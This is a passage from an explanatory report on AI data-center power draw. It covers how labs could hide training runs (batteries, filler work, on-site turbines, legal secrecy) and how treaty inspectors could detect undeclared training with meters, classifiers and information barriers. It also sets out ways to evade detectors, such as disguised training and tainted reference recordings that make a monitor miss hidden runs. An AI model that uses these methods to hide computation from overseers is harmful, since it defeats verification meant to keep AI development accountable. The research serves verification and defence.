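At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, a battery large enough to hide the day-long pause would cost $360 million. The site would then have to use up the stored energy slowly enough to avoid an obvious drop in its grid draw, which would take 15 days if it drew 5 megawatts less than usual. Filler work would hide the same pause for $180,000, and useful work would hide it for free.

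### What smoothing leaves visible

A battery returns nearly all the energy it takes in, so it barely changes a site's monthly electricity use. Filler work and power floors increase that use, so an analyst who didn't know about the 10.5% overhead would overestimate the computation by about that much.

The heat also remains. A rack battery doesn't change how much power the chips draw or how much they warm the coolant, so coolant readings still show when a run starts and ends. Filler work makes the chips give off more heat.

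Smoothing power draw for the grid is also different from hiding a run from an inspector's detector. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, hiding a run took at least 93% more computation.

### Trading the grid meter for a smokestack

A lab can keep its load out of the electric utility's records by generating its own electricity, but it then has to burn fuel. A gas turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 286 megawatts of fuel to produce 100 megawatts. The gas company meters this fuel, so there is still a record of the site's energy use. Burning diesel instead would take about 690,000 liters a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks.

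The turbines also need air permits, and at Colossus 2 their exhaust showed up in satellite data. Labs build such plants mainly because they can't get grid power soon enough. A lab that uses one to hide its power use avoids leaving a private record at one utility, but it produces heat and exhaust that anyone with a suitable satellite can look for.

### Secrecy by contract and by law

Hiding some figures by legal means can cost less than hiding them through engineering. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before they name the company behind a project. When a US utility asks a state commission to approve a special contract for a data center, the public copy may have the customer's name, load or price blacked out. Commission staff can still read the full version, and so can other parties that sign a confidentiality agreement.

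These arrangements work better against journalists and neighbors than against an intelligence service, which needs only one careless or disloyal person with access. Redacting a number also does little to protect it if an analyst can calculate it from the cooling equipment. The CIA similarly worked out the power use of secret Soviet plants from published facts, despite Soviet censorship.

Companies have also claimed that energy and water figures are trade secrets. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued the newspaper *The Oregonian* to avoid releasing Google's water use, because Google considered it a trade secret. The city dropped the case in late 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water the previous year. A rival could have learned almost nothing about the timing of AI training from annual water totals for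 a site that also serves other Google products.

The European Union collects figures for individual sites but keeps them from the public. Its energy-efficiency directive requires larger data centers to publish their energy data, except where the law protects business secrets. But the 2024 regulation that set up the European database requires the Commission and national governments to keep every site's figures confidential, on the grounds that they affect the owner's commercial interests.

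### The case for disclosure

Residents have practical reasons to want these figures. A new data center may compete with them for water, and its turbines may pollute their air. The utility's other customers may have to pay for power lines and generators it builds to meet demand that never materializes. Residents and customers can't judge a proposed contract if the size of the load is redacted.

Grid operators need more detail, and sooner. After its first alert on large loads in 2025, NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risks from computing sites. An operator can't prepare for the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts of demand without knowing how each site will react to a fault.

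Companies have some legitimate commercial reasons for secrecy. A rival could combine a site's annual energy use with its capacity to estimate how much of the site sits idle, and a landowner who knew the buyer's plans could raise the price. But most of these concerns fade once the site is open. A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish each site's annual energy and water totals, which don't reveal when training runs happen, and give regulators the detailed load data in confidence.

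### What to protect first

The main security standards for frontier labs focus on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection by how capable an attacker each should stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar protection. None of them makes hiding a site's power use a central goal. Military rules on stray electronic signals, known as TEMPEST, come closer because they can require filters on power lines, but those filters keep eavesdroppers from recovering data and don't hide how much power a building uses.

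That priority is probably right, because a thief with the weights has the model itself, while a rival with the load record has mostly dates and a rough idea of scale. For a lab that also wants to protect its training schedule, a reasonable order of spending at a 100-megawatt site would be:

| Priority | Measure | What it protects | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit who can read fast load and cooling data | timing and rhythm | staff time and legal fees |
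| 2 | Give the chips useful work between runs | the start and end of runs | almost nothing |
| 3 | Use smoothing that the grid company requires anyway | rhythm | little beyond the cost of compliance |
| 4 | Fill unavoidable pauses with filler work | timing | up to $180,000 a day |
| 5 | Buy rack batteries only for secrecy | rhythm | $35 million |
| 6 | Build a power plant only for secrecy | the utility's record of the load | a power plant and its fuel |

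Limiting access comes first because it covers both the utility's records and the building's own telemetry. A contract can restrict which utility employees see the fast readings and how long the utility keeps them, while still giving the grid operator the data it needs. Rack batteries rank low if bought only for security, because they hide the type of work but not its scale or duration.

The location of a large site, its approximate capacity and its annual energy and water use aren't worth protecting. A capable rival can find or estimate most of these anyway, and a company that fights to keep them secret loses goodwill in the towns where it needs permits. The date when a major training run will finish is worth much more effort to protect, because it is the date most useful to a thief.

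## Using power measurements to check a treaty

Power readings that a lab may want to hide from a rival could also help it prove to an inspector that it is complying with an agreement. Unlike a spy, an inspector can put meters next to the machines, compare the readings with what the operator has to declare about their use, and ask questions when the two don't match.

### What an inspector would have to confirm

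A treaty on AI training might forbid undeclared data centers, training on chips declared for inference, and training runs above a FLOP limit. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work ran as described, that this work follows the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Power meters help mainly with the third task, finding undeclared work at declared data centers.

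| Rule | What power or heat can show | What the inspector also needs |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared sites | a large load or a warm building that nobody has declared | records of where each chip went, site visits, intelligence |
| No training on inference chips | a fast trace that doesn't match the declared work | meters near the chips and a recording of the permitted work |
| No run above a FLOP limit | how many hours the chips were busy | proof of how much computing the declared jobs needed |

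Power measurements are least useful for checking the first rule, because a country might hide a site from satellites. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest tracking the chips instead in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory, count it at its data center and use cameras to check that it stays there.

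For the second rule, an inspector could use a fast power trace, but Baker and colleagues consider a simple split into training and inference too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. The split could still reduce the work if a treaty restricts only model development, because inspectors would then need to look closely only at the chips that might be doing it.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a physical restriction that doesn't depend on power readings. In their example, a group of 128 H100s training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second with other groups. During inference, the group receives about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Network equipment could cap the traffic at 125 kilobytes a second each way, and cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the equipment. By their estimate, training across groups would be about 100 times slower even if developers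 cut the traffic it requires 10,000-fold. The cap might also prevent the chips from generating images or video.

For the third rule, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. A meter on each server's power supply shows how many hours its chips were active, and the verifier works out how many of those hours the declared work needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

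The 100-megawatt H100 site in the earlier example has about 79,000 chips, which run for 171 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization, the declared 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of those hours. But an operator who secretly reached 54% would have hours left for other work, so a cautious verifier might assume 54%. At that rate, the declared run takes only 127 million chip-hours, and the other 44 million would be enough for 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An honest operator whose ordinary software reaches only 40% would therefore appear to have room for a hidden run more than eight times the European threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilization that operators can reach in practice, and helping honest operators reach it.

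A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but this leaves the wide margin for hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for the A100. It could also check whether each chip's power trace matches the pattern expected from the declared job. All of these methods assume that the declared job was real. To confirm that, the verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the job on separate computers that both sides trust.

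### The chip's own readings or the inspector's meter

Nvidia's GPUs already report their power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings are free to collect and don't expose the model or its data. However, the operator controls the software that reads them, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Forgery is a bigger problem for a treaty inspector, who has to check the owner of the machines, than for a cloud company checking its customers, because the cloud company controls the machines itself.

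In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari state that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with these readings. They call for hardware that protects the readings at the source, digital signatures on the data, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to help check a treaty. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

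An inspector's own meter avoids this problem. It usually provides one signal instead of nine, but at a far higher rate. The inspector needs access to the building to install it, and the operator will want limits on what the meter reveals. Baker and colleagues propose putting the meters in tamper-evident cases, watching them with cameras, and searching for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The operator could take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they contain only metering hardware.

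The two kinds of reading can also be checked against each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that a desktop computer's GPU reported with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. In some jobs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. The plug recorded that extra load, which the GPU's readings could not capture.

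### Recognizing training

One way to check inference chips is to teach a detector to recognize training. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements reported by the GPU itself. They gave these to a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer.

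The program classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly in runs it hadn't seen. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. It was also at least 99% accurate on ordinary workloads on GPU models missing from its examples, so a regulator might not have to start again with each new chip.

Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp did a similar test with an external meter in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

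One classifier of power measurements separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that weren't in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% when the meter's rate was reduced to 38,000 readings a second, so a working version could use a much cheaper meter.

When the operator disguised training in ways the classifiers hadn't seen, detection fell to 43–87% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases and 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%.

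A classifier can also mislabel honest work that differs from its examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from another H200 experiment. The version whose examples included disguised training detected all three hidden runs in one group, but it also labeled every window of prompt-reading as training. The version without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but missed one hidden run completely. An inspector using either version at a new site wouldn't know in advance which mistake to expect.

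### Flagging anything undeclared

Scher and Thiergart suggest training the detector to recognize permitted work instead. An inspector would get temporary access to the operator's code and record the chips' power draw while they did approved work. After that, the inspector would need only the meter, unless its readings stopped matching the recordings. Forbidden work would be harder to hide because its power draw would have to resemble that of a particular permitted job, not just differ from that of training.

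Kimpson tested this idea with a coil on one H200, using 23.4 hours of current readings. The detector compared the shape of the current in five-second windows and ignored its absolute size. It was an isolation forest trained on three kinds of permitted activity: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. An isolation forest repeatedly splits its examples at random. A window unlike the others is separated from the rest after only a few splits and gets a high score. The detector raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

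On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5.1 seconds to four minutes among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The results are impressive for a detector built without examples of training. However, 47 of the 188 episodes began while an alarm was already on, so the median delay covers only the other 141. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the hidden work to evade this detector.

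The choice between the two methods depends partly on the treaty. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier that had learned from examples of training raised no alarm. Those alarms are correct if the treaty requires operators to declare every job, but they are false if it bans only training, and a customer running weather simulations could then waste inspectors' time.

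As in the simulations of a whole data center, Kimpson's monitor also flagged training that discarded every update.

### Why the reference recording has to be clean

The reference recordings alone determine what the detector treats as permitted work, and the operator controls the machines while the inspector makes those recordings. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the detector on permitted work and another to set the alarm threshold.

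Some mistakes in these recordings are obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day.

Other mistakes have no warning signs. In another test, the first set contained only answer-writing, while the second also included idle time. The detector gave the idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, but it also raised no alarms on the permitted work, so its record looked even better than the working monitor's.

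Training in either set of recordings can also make the detector miss hidden training runs. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the detector no longer caught the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. An inspector therefore has to watch the whole recording session and know what is running throughout.

To test a monitor that isn't raising alarms, inspectors can ask the operator to run a job that both sides know is training. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed the better-hidden run. The test job should therefore resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training that worries inspectors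 would.

The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough check, references taken from about four minutes of answer-writing on one day flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days. Kimpson's main reference, recorded over several days, flagged 0.6% on the test day.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip, but 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took one inspector an hour to check, the treaty would need about 11,000 inspectors on duty at all times.

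| Assumed false-alarm rate | Per chip per day | Across 100,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: 3.06% of 30-second windows | 88 | 8.8 million |
| Kimpson: one in 8.8 hours | 2.7 | 270,000 |
| Kimpson: upper limit for answer-writing | 151 | 15 million |
| One false alarm a day at the whole site | one in 274 years | 1 |

The first row counts each flagged window separately, but a monitor could combine several before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also has an adjustable threshold, so a regulator could reduce false alarms but would then miss more training.

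The third row shows that the true false-alarm rate is very uncertain. Kimpson's test day included only 0.475 hours of declared answer-writing, with no false alarms. When no false alarms occur in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3 ÷ T, which here is 6.3 an hour. To show by the same method that 100,000 chips would raise no more than one false alarm a day, a researcher would need 7.2 million chip-hours without any. Collecting that much data would take more than 800 years on one chip, or three days on 100,000.

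Inspectors don't need to follow up every alarm, because a large run uses thousands of chips at once. Suppose each chip independently gives a false alarm once every 8.8 hours on average, and each alarm lasts 10 seconds. About 31 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and that number would almost never exceed 70 by chance. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would add about 1,000 alarms.

In practice, false alarms on different chips won't be independent. A legitimate software update could change the power trace of every chip running the updated model and set off tens of thousands of alarms at once. The operator could announce updates in advance and let the inspector record the new version's power trace first.

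Inspectors could also meter only a sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, 100 randomly placed meters would have a 99.4% chance of covering at least one of them. This assumes the operator doesn't know which chips have meters. At Kimpson's rate, those 100 meters would still raise about 270 false alarms a day. Most of these false alarms would probably be short, while a hidden run that lasted weeks should keep an alarm on.

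### After an alarm

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that a chip's current didn't match the declared work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself mean that anyone broke the rules. For unclear findings like this, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious steps:

1. The inspector asks the operator for an explanation, such as an unannounced update or a mistake in the declaration.
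2. If the answer isn't convincing, inspectors concentrate on the suspicious machines. They might take more samples, rerun more of the declared work and interview the staff.
3. They can then ask for access that the treaty doesn't normally allow, up to reading the operator's code.
4. In an extreme case, they can demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate.

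Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, a code review would either uncover a violation or show that the reference recordings need updating. They do not specify how often inspectors may demand a review. This gap would be a serious problem if false alarms were frequent, because every review exposes some of the lab's most valuable secrets.

A power meter is well suited to confirming a shutdown, since chips without power can't compute. But a shutdown is expensive. At the rack price and five-year life used earlier, each idle day at a 100-megawatt site wastes about $1.5 million of the racks' value, not counting lost business.

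Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unclear findings. Otherwise, a country might spread one large violation over many small incidents, none of them clear enough to punish.

### From one chip to a data center

Kimpson's recordings total 23.4 chip-hours, which a site with 100,000 chips accumulates in less than a second. Gargiulo and Kulp also used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight GPUs at once in one server and detected at least 99.6% of the multi-GPU training, even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways. That suggests coordination between chips makes training easier to recognize, but they didn't test training across several servers.

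The variety of permitted work may be a bigger obstacle. Kimpson's detector had to learn three kinds of work with one small model, while a commercial site may serve dozens of models to millions of people. Each added kind of permitted work could make hidden training harder to distinguish. The margin was already small, with an alarm threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the hidden run closest to permitted work.

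The number of meters is another practical problem. At a 100,000-chip site, measuring each GPU separately would take 100,000 coils, and measuring each eight-GPU server would take 12,500 meters. Baker and colleagues accept that one meter per rack might be enough if the treaty can tolerate larger errors. The facility-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would need only a few meters on the building's supply, but those couldn't show which machines were training.

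In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that, with a serious effort, recordings of permitted work could be ready for use within two years. Two years later, the public evidence for using the method with an external meter comes from one chip. Baker and colleagues still list the meters, tamper-proof server cases and reliable predictions of a job's power trace as unfinished work.

A useful next step would be to monitor 500 GPUs for 90 days while they serve several models to real users and a separate team tries to hide training among that work. This would provide about 1.1 million chip-hours of data. If the monitor raised no false alarms, inspectors could expect at most about seven false alarms a day from 100,000 similar chips.

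## Letting inspectors see what rivals should not

A lab that steadies its power draw with batteries, or keeps its meter readings secret, makes its training activity harder for both spies and treaty inspectors to infer. Giving the readings only to inspectors doesn't fully solve this problem, because under an agreement between the United States and China, the inspectors might report to the rival government.

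### Four positions

The case for hiding power data by default is that a lab loses control of its readings once they leave the site. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that data shared with a government agency may leak, and that the agency becomes a target. Even the fear of leaks could make developers race harder to stay ahead of them. But they are writing about monitoring features built into chips, and they favor narrow monitoring over none. Their work only implies the argument for hiding everything, and doing so would leave governments unable to check whether an agreement was being kept.

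Exposing the signature by default would let small countries and independent researchers check a site without trusting a sealed device or an inspection agency. Nobody seems to propose this outright, though Hendrycks and Khoja come closest by arguing that rivals should see more of each other's AI projects. With full exposure, a thief could also learn when a finished model first exists. Full exposure may also be impossible on the outside power feed, because some grid companies limit the power swings that carry the signature.

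Baker and colleagues make the most developed case for showing the evidence only to inspectors. Governments might accept checks they would otherwise refuse if both sides had examined the measuring devices and agreed on what data could leave the site. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar restrictions for decades. However, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states were less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI because AI security was a fairly low priority at the time.

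The view that load data would tell rivals little is stronger for a site's existence and size than for the dates of a training run and the kind of work the chips are doing, which pictures rarely show. This view, too, is only implied, mainly by how much analysts already publish about large sites. On this view, if a rival can find a campus and estimate its capacity from pictures, a load curve may add little, and the lab would do better to guard its model weights. But an inspector needs evidence about the kind of work, and a spy wants that as well as the dates.

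Showing inspectors only is therefore the most promising position, if the measuring system can keep the two audiences apart.

### Where the meter sits

A battery between the grid and the chips can flatten the load on the outside feed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. To keep the outside feed flat, the battery has to charge and discharge once in every training step, so its power flow has the same rhythm as the training.

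If we ignore losses, the flows add up:

Power to the chips = power from the outside feed + power from the battery

The battery's contribution is negative while it charges. In the earlier example, the computers drew 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds of each step and 70 megawatts for the other 0.3:

| Meter | While computing | While exchanging results | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside feed | 91 MW | 91 MW | 0 MW |
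| Battery | 9 MW | −21 MW | 30 MW |
| Cable to the chips | 100 MW | 70 MW | 30 MW |

The two inside meters, on the chips and the battery, each record the full 30-megawatt swing, while a utility employee or a spy at the substation sees a constant 91 megawatts. An inspector with all three meters can also check whether the supply matches what the chips draw. If the chips draw 100 megawatts while the feed and the battery supply only 95, the other 5 must come from an unmetered source.

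In practice the outside feed won't be perfectly flat. The rack battery that Jensen and colleagues built would leave 1.6% of a one-second swing, or about half a megawatt here, which a sensitive meter might still pick up. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated equipment that weakens the signal at frequencies near the training rhythm. Removing half the signal lowered the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. Even when the equipment removed 90 to 100% of the signal at the most damaging frequencies, the detector found 45 to 63% of runs. Partial smoothing therefore may not hide the rhythm from someone with fast grid data.

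If one large battery serves a building, the inspector needs only a few power meters inside, but if the batteries are in the racks, a 100-megawatt site with 100-kilowatt racks needs about 1,000 meters, one in each rack. Meters that close to the chips can also collect more sensitive data, which gives the lab more reason to restrict what data leaves them. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

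Moving the meter doesn't help when the chips themselves smooth the load. Filler work makes the chips draw extra power during lulls, so the load is flat on every cable. Nvidia's power floors are less of a problem because they leave part of the swing. A treaty could ask operators to smooth with batteries where they can, since a battery wastes less energy and leaves the full swing measurable on the cable between the battery and the chips.

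### How much detail to release, and how soon

How much detail an inspector needs depends on the treaty's rule. If the treaty limits only the total amount of computation, a fast power trace may not be useful enough to justify the secrets it could expose. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues used to bound hidden computation, a second-by-second trace gives no more information about the total than the energy reading, though it would probably give somewhat more on real hardware. If the treaty forbids training at a site, the inspector needs the fast trace, with at least two readings a second.

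Sharing power data at an intermediate level of detail is a poor compromise. Averaging over 15 minutes hides the rhythm of the power draw, which gives the inspector most of the evidence about the kind of work, but a spy can still tell when a run started and ended to within 15 minutes.

Delaying the release protects the lab better, because a thief wants to know soon after a model is finished. But a delay also gives a cheater time. Running steadily, the 100-megawatt H100 site from the earlier calculation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days and 10²⁶ in about 38. A week's delay would therefore be tolerable for the higher threshold but too long for the lower one.

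The inspector and the public can get different data at different times. An on-site device could check the fast trace immediately, while the lab publishes only an annual total.

### Keeping the raw data on site

The simplest way to keep the raw data on site is for inspectors to read the meter's log there, with the owner's staff watching. Baker and colleagues borrow this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more generally that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But an inspector who reads the log learns the dates of every training run and can report them to a rival government.

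An information barrier is a device, together with rules for using it, that takes a sensitive measurement and gives the inspector only an agreed answer, often just yes or no. Tolk (2007) explains in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that the inspector must be sure the displayed answer is authentic, and the host must be sure nothing secret gets out.

### How arms control handled warheads

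*Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that the United States and Russia have mostly verified their treaties by counting missiles and other delivery vehicles. A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspectors to examine individual warheads without learning how they are built. Researchers developed two main ways to do this.

In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on properties that a real warhead should have. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives as examples the total mass of plutonium and the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The device measures the agreed properties behind a barrier and shows only whether the object passed each test. But a cheater knows the list and can build a fake to satisfy it. The list itself may also reveal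 something about the design.

In the template method, the device compares the inspected object with one that both sides accept as genuine. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, that compares the gamma radiation from two objects using only 16 numbers. Staff at Pantex, the US warhead plant in Texas, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in sealed containers.

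A template warhead is useless if it is fake. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors take one from a randomly chosen deployed missile during a surprise visit. The country relies on that missile to deter an attack, so its warhead is presumably real.

Inspectors can even compare two warheads without recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a method. The host first loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead should add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another, the host loads them with 700 and 300. A genuine warhead brings both to 1,000, and the inspector sees only the equal totals. The inspector also chooses at random which loaded detectors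 go with the template and which with the object under test, so a host who loads them dishonestly risks getting caught.

These methods have a longer record in laboratories than in treaties. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on a system for checking attributes of plutonium from weapons programs until political support faded. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Convincing both sides that the barrier works as claimed remains one of the hardest parts.

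### What carries over to data centers

Both approaches have an equivalent for power data. An attribute might be "no lasting training rhythm today" or "less than 2,500 megawatt-hours today". A template would be a recording of permitted work, and Kimpson makes this comparison directly. His detector reduces each five-second window of current to 25 numbers, not many more than the 16 in Sandia's system, so a fairly simple device could probably compare new readings with the template.

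Getting a template that both sides trust is much harder for data centers, because they have no equivalent of the warhead on a deployed missile. Recording the chips while they serve real customers wouldn't be enough, because a hidden training job can run at the same time.

Data centers are also harder to inspect this way than warheads, which change little over the years and might be tested only once. A data center changes its models often, and the device would have to give answers for years. A single answer discloses very little, but one every five minutes adds up to 288 a day, enough to show when the site's work changed. Loading the detector in advance wouldn't work either, because the host would need to know the power trace beforehand, and the timing of real training drifts.

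The lab also has to be willing to share the answer to the inspector's question. The owner of a genuine warhead wants the inspector to know that it is genuine. But a device that answers "Is this site training?" shows a rival when training starts and ends. It is better to ask "Did today's work match the declaration?", as long as the declaration stays secret too.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for network traffic that suggests how to keep monitoring data secret. The device sends the verifier a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data center. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing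 them to the verifier. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

A lab could commit to a declaration in the same way. Before the work starts, it would add random text to the declaration, so that nobody can find the contents by trying likely dates, and hand over a hash of the result. The device on the site would hold the full declaration and compare it with the power trace.

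### One site under three release rules

Suppose a treaty allows training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP if the lab declares them. The 100-megawatt H100 site trains a declared model for 30 days, which takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then serves customers for 60 days. During the run it draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. While it serves customers, its power varies between 60 megawatts at night and 100 in the afternoon, averaging 80, or 1,920 megawatt-hours a day.

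| What leaves the site | What the inspector learns | What a spy with the same data learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, two readings a second | the training rhythm for 30 days and none for the next 60; the total energy | when the run started and ended, almost to the second; the length of its steps; its stalls; how customer demand varies through the day |
| Daily energy total | an upper limit on the computation, but not what kind of work it was | the start and end of the run to within a day; its rough size |
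| One yes or no a day | whether each day's work matched the sealed declaration | almost nothing from 90 yeses; the date of any no |

The daily total is the worst of the three rules for this treaty because it shows the spy the end date but doesn't let the inspector confirm compliance. The site used 115 gigawatt-hours in the last 60 days, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training at the efficiency assumed earlier. The inspector couldn't tell from the totals whether the site was serving customers or running an undeclared training job above the limit.

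The full trace gives the inspector the most information but also exposes the most about the lab. The yes-or-no rule gives the inspector the answer the treaty requires and reveals very little else, but nobody appears to have built a barrier that applies such a rule to data-center power.

It would also make mistakes. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a day-long test that gave three false alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, the 60 days of customer service would have about a 9% chance of producing at least one false "no". The inspector would then need to see the raw trace for that day. The device could keep the trace in storage that opens only with keys from both sides, so they could examine the disputed day and leave the others sealed.

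The inspector could also examine only a sample of the raw trace. A random sample of 100 of the 2,160 hours would have about a 90% chance of including at least one hour from two days of hidden training. But the sampled hours would be less than a day apart on average, so the inspector could still date the declared run fairly well. The sample would therefore need to go through an information barrier too.

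### Who builds the device

Besides tamper-evident cases and random tear-downs, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. The inspector would also rely on a trusted supply chain.

A device that reveals less is harder to trust. A plain meter that reports every reading contains little that anyone could tamper with, but an information barrier needs a processor to run the detector. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can assure both sides that a chip is free of tampering by a highly capable adversary.

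Their network device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It sends the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can check that only correct hashes leave. The same principle could work for power. The inspector would supply the processor, and the operator would control the room and monitor the processor's only output wire. If the processor may send only one yes or no, at a fixed time each day, even a tampered one can't leak more than one bit a day through that wire. The operator could catch a false accusation by running the same published program on its own copy of the readings. The operator would still have to search for hidden radios, and the inspector would have to check that nobody had bypassed the meter.

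Companies have good reason to insist on checks like these. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a hardware backdoor to let government agencies listen to voice messages. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

### What a stolen feed would disclose

Keeping full live traces at the sites avoids creating a central archive of them. A thief who stole one site's trace would learn when its training runs ended. An agency that collected the traces from every lab would hold the dates and approximate sizes of all their runs, so it would be a far more valuable target than any one site's meter.

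A stolen list of yes-or-no answers would be much less useful. Forgery would be a greater danger than theft, because a false "no" could start a dispute between governments. The device should therefore sign each answer digitally, and the operator should keep its own copy.

### Smoothing without suspicion

A lab may have to install a battery to meet the grid company's limits on power swings, so a battery alone is not a sign of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues make the same point about smoothing in general. A treaty could let operators smooth freely if they declare the battery's size and position and accept a meter behind it. An undeclared battery or a refusal to allow the meter would be a reason to investigate.

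The size of a battery also gives some indication of its purpose. The 12.5-megawatt-hour battery in the earlier example could hide a 75-megawatt drop for 10 minutes. Hiding a day-long pause would take 144 times that capacity, and a lab that wants a battery that large should expect to explain why. It may have an innocent reason, such as buying power when it is cheap.

Filler work is harder to clear of suspicion, because it looks the same as useful computation on the meter. A lab that uses it to steady its load on the grid could declare the program and let inspectors record the chips' current while it runs. Inspectors could also ask the lab to switch it off for a few minutes at random times, if the grid company can tolerate the resulting swings in demand.
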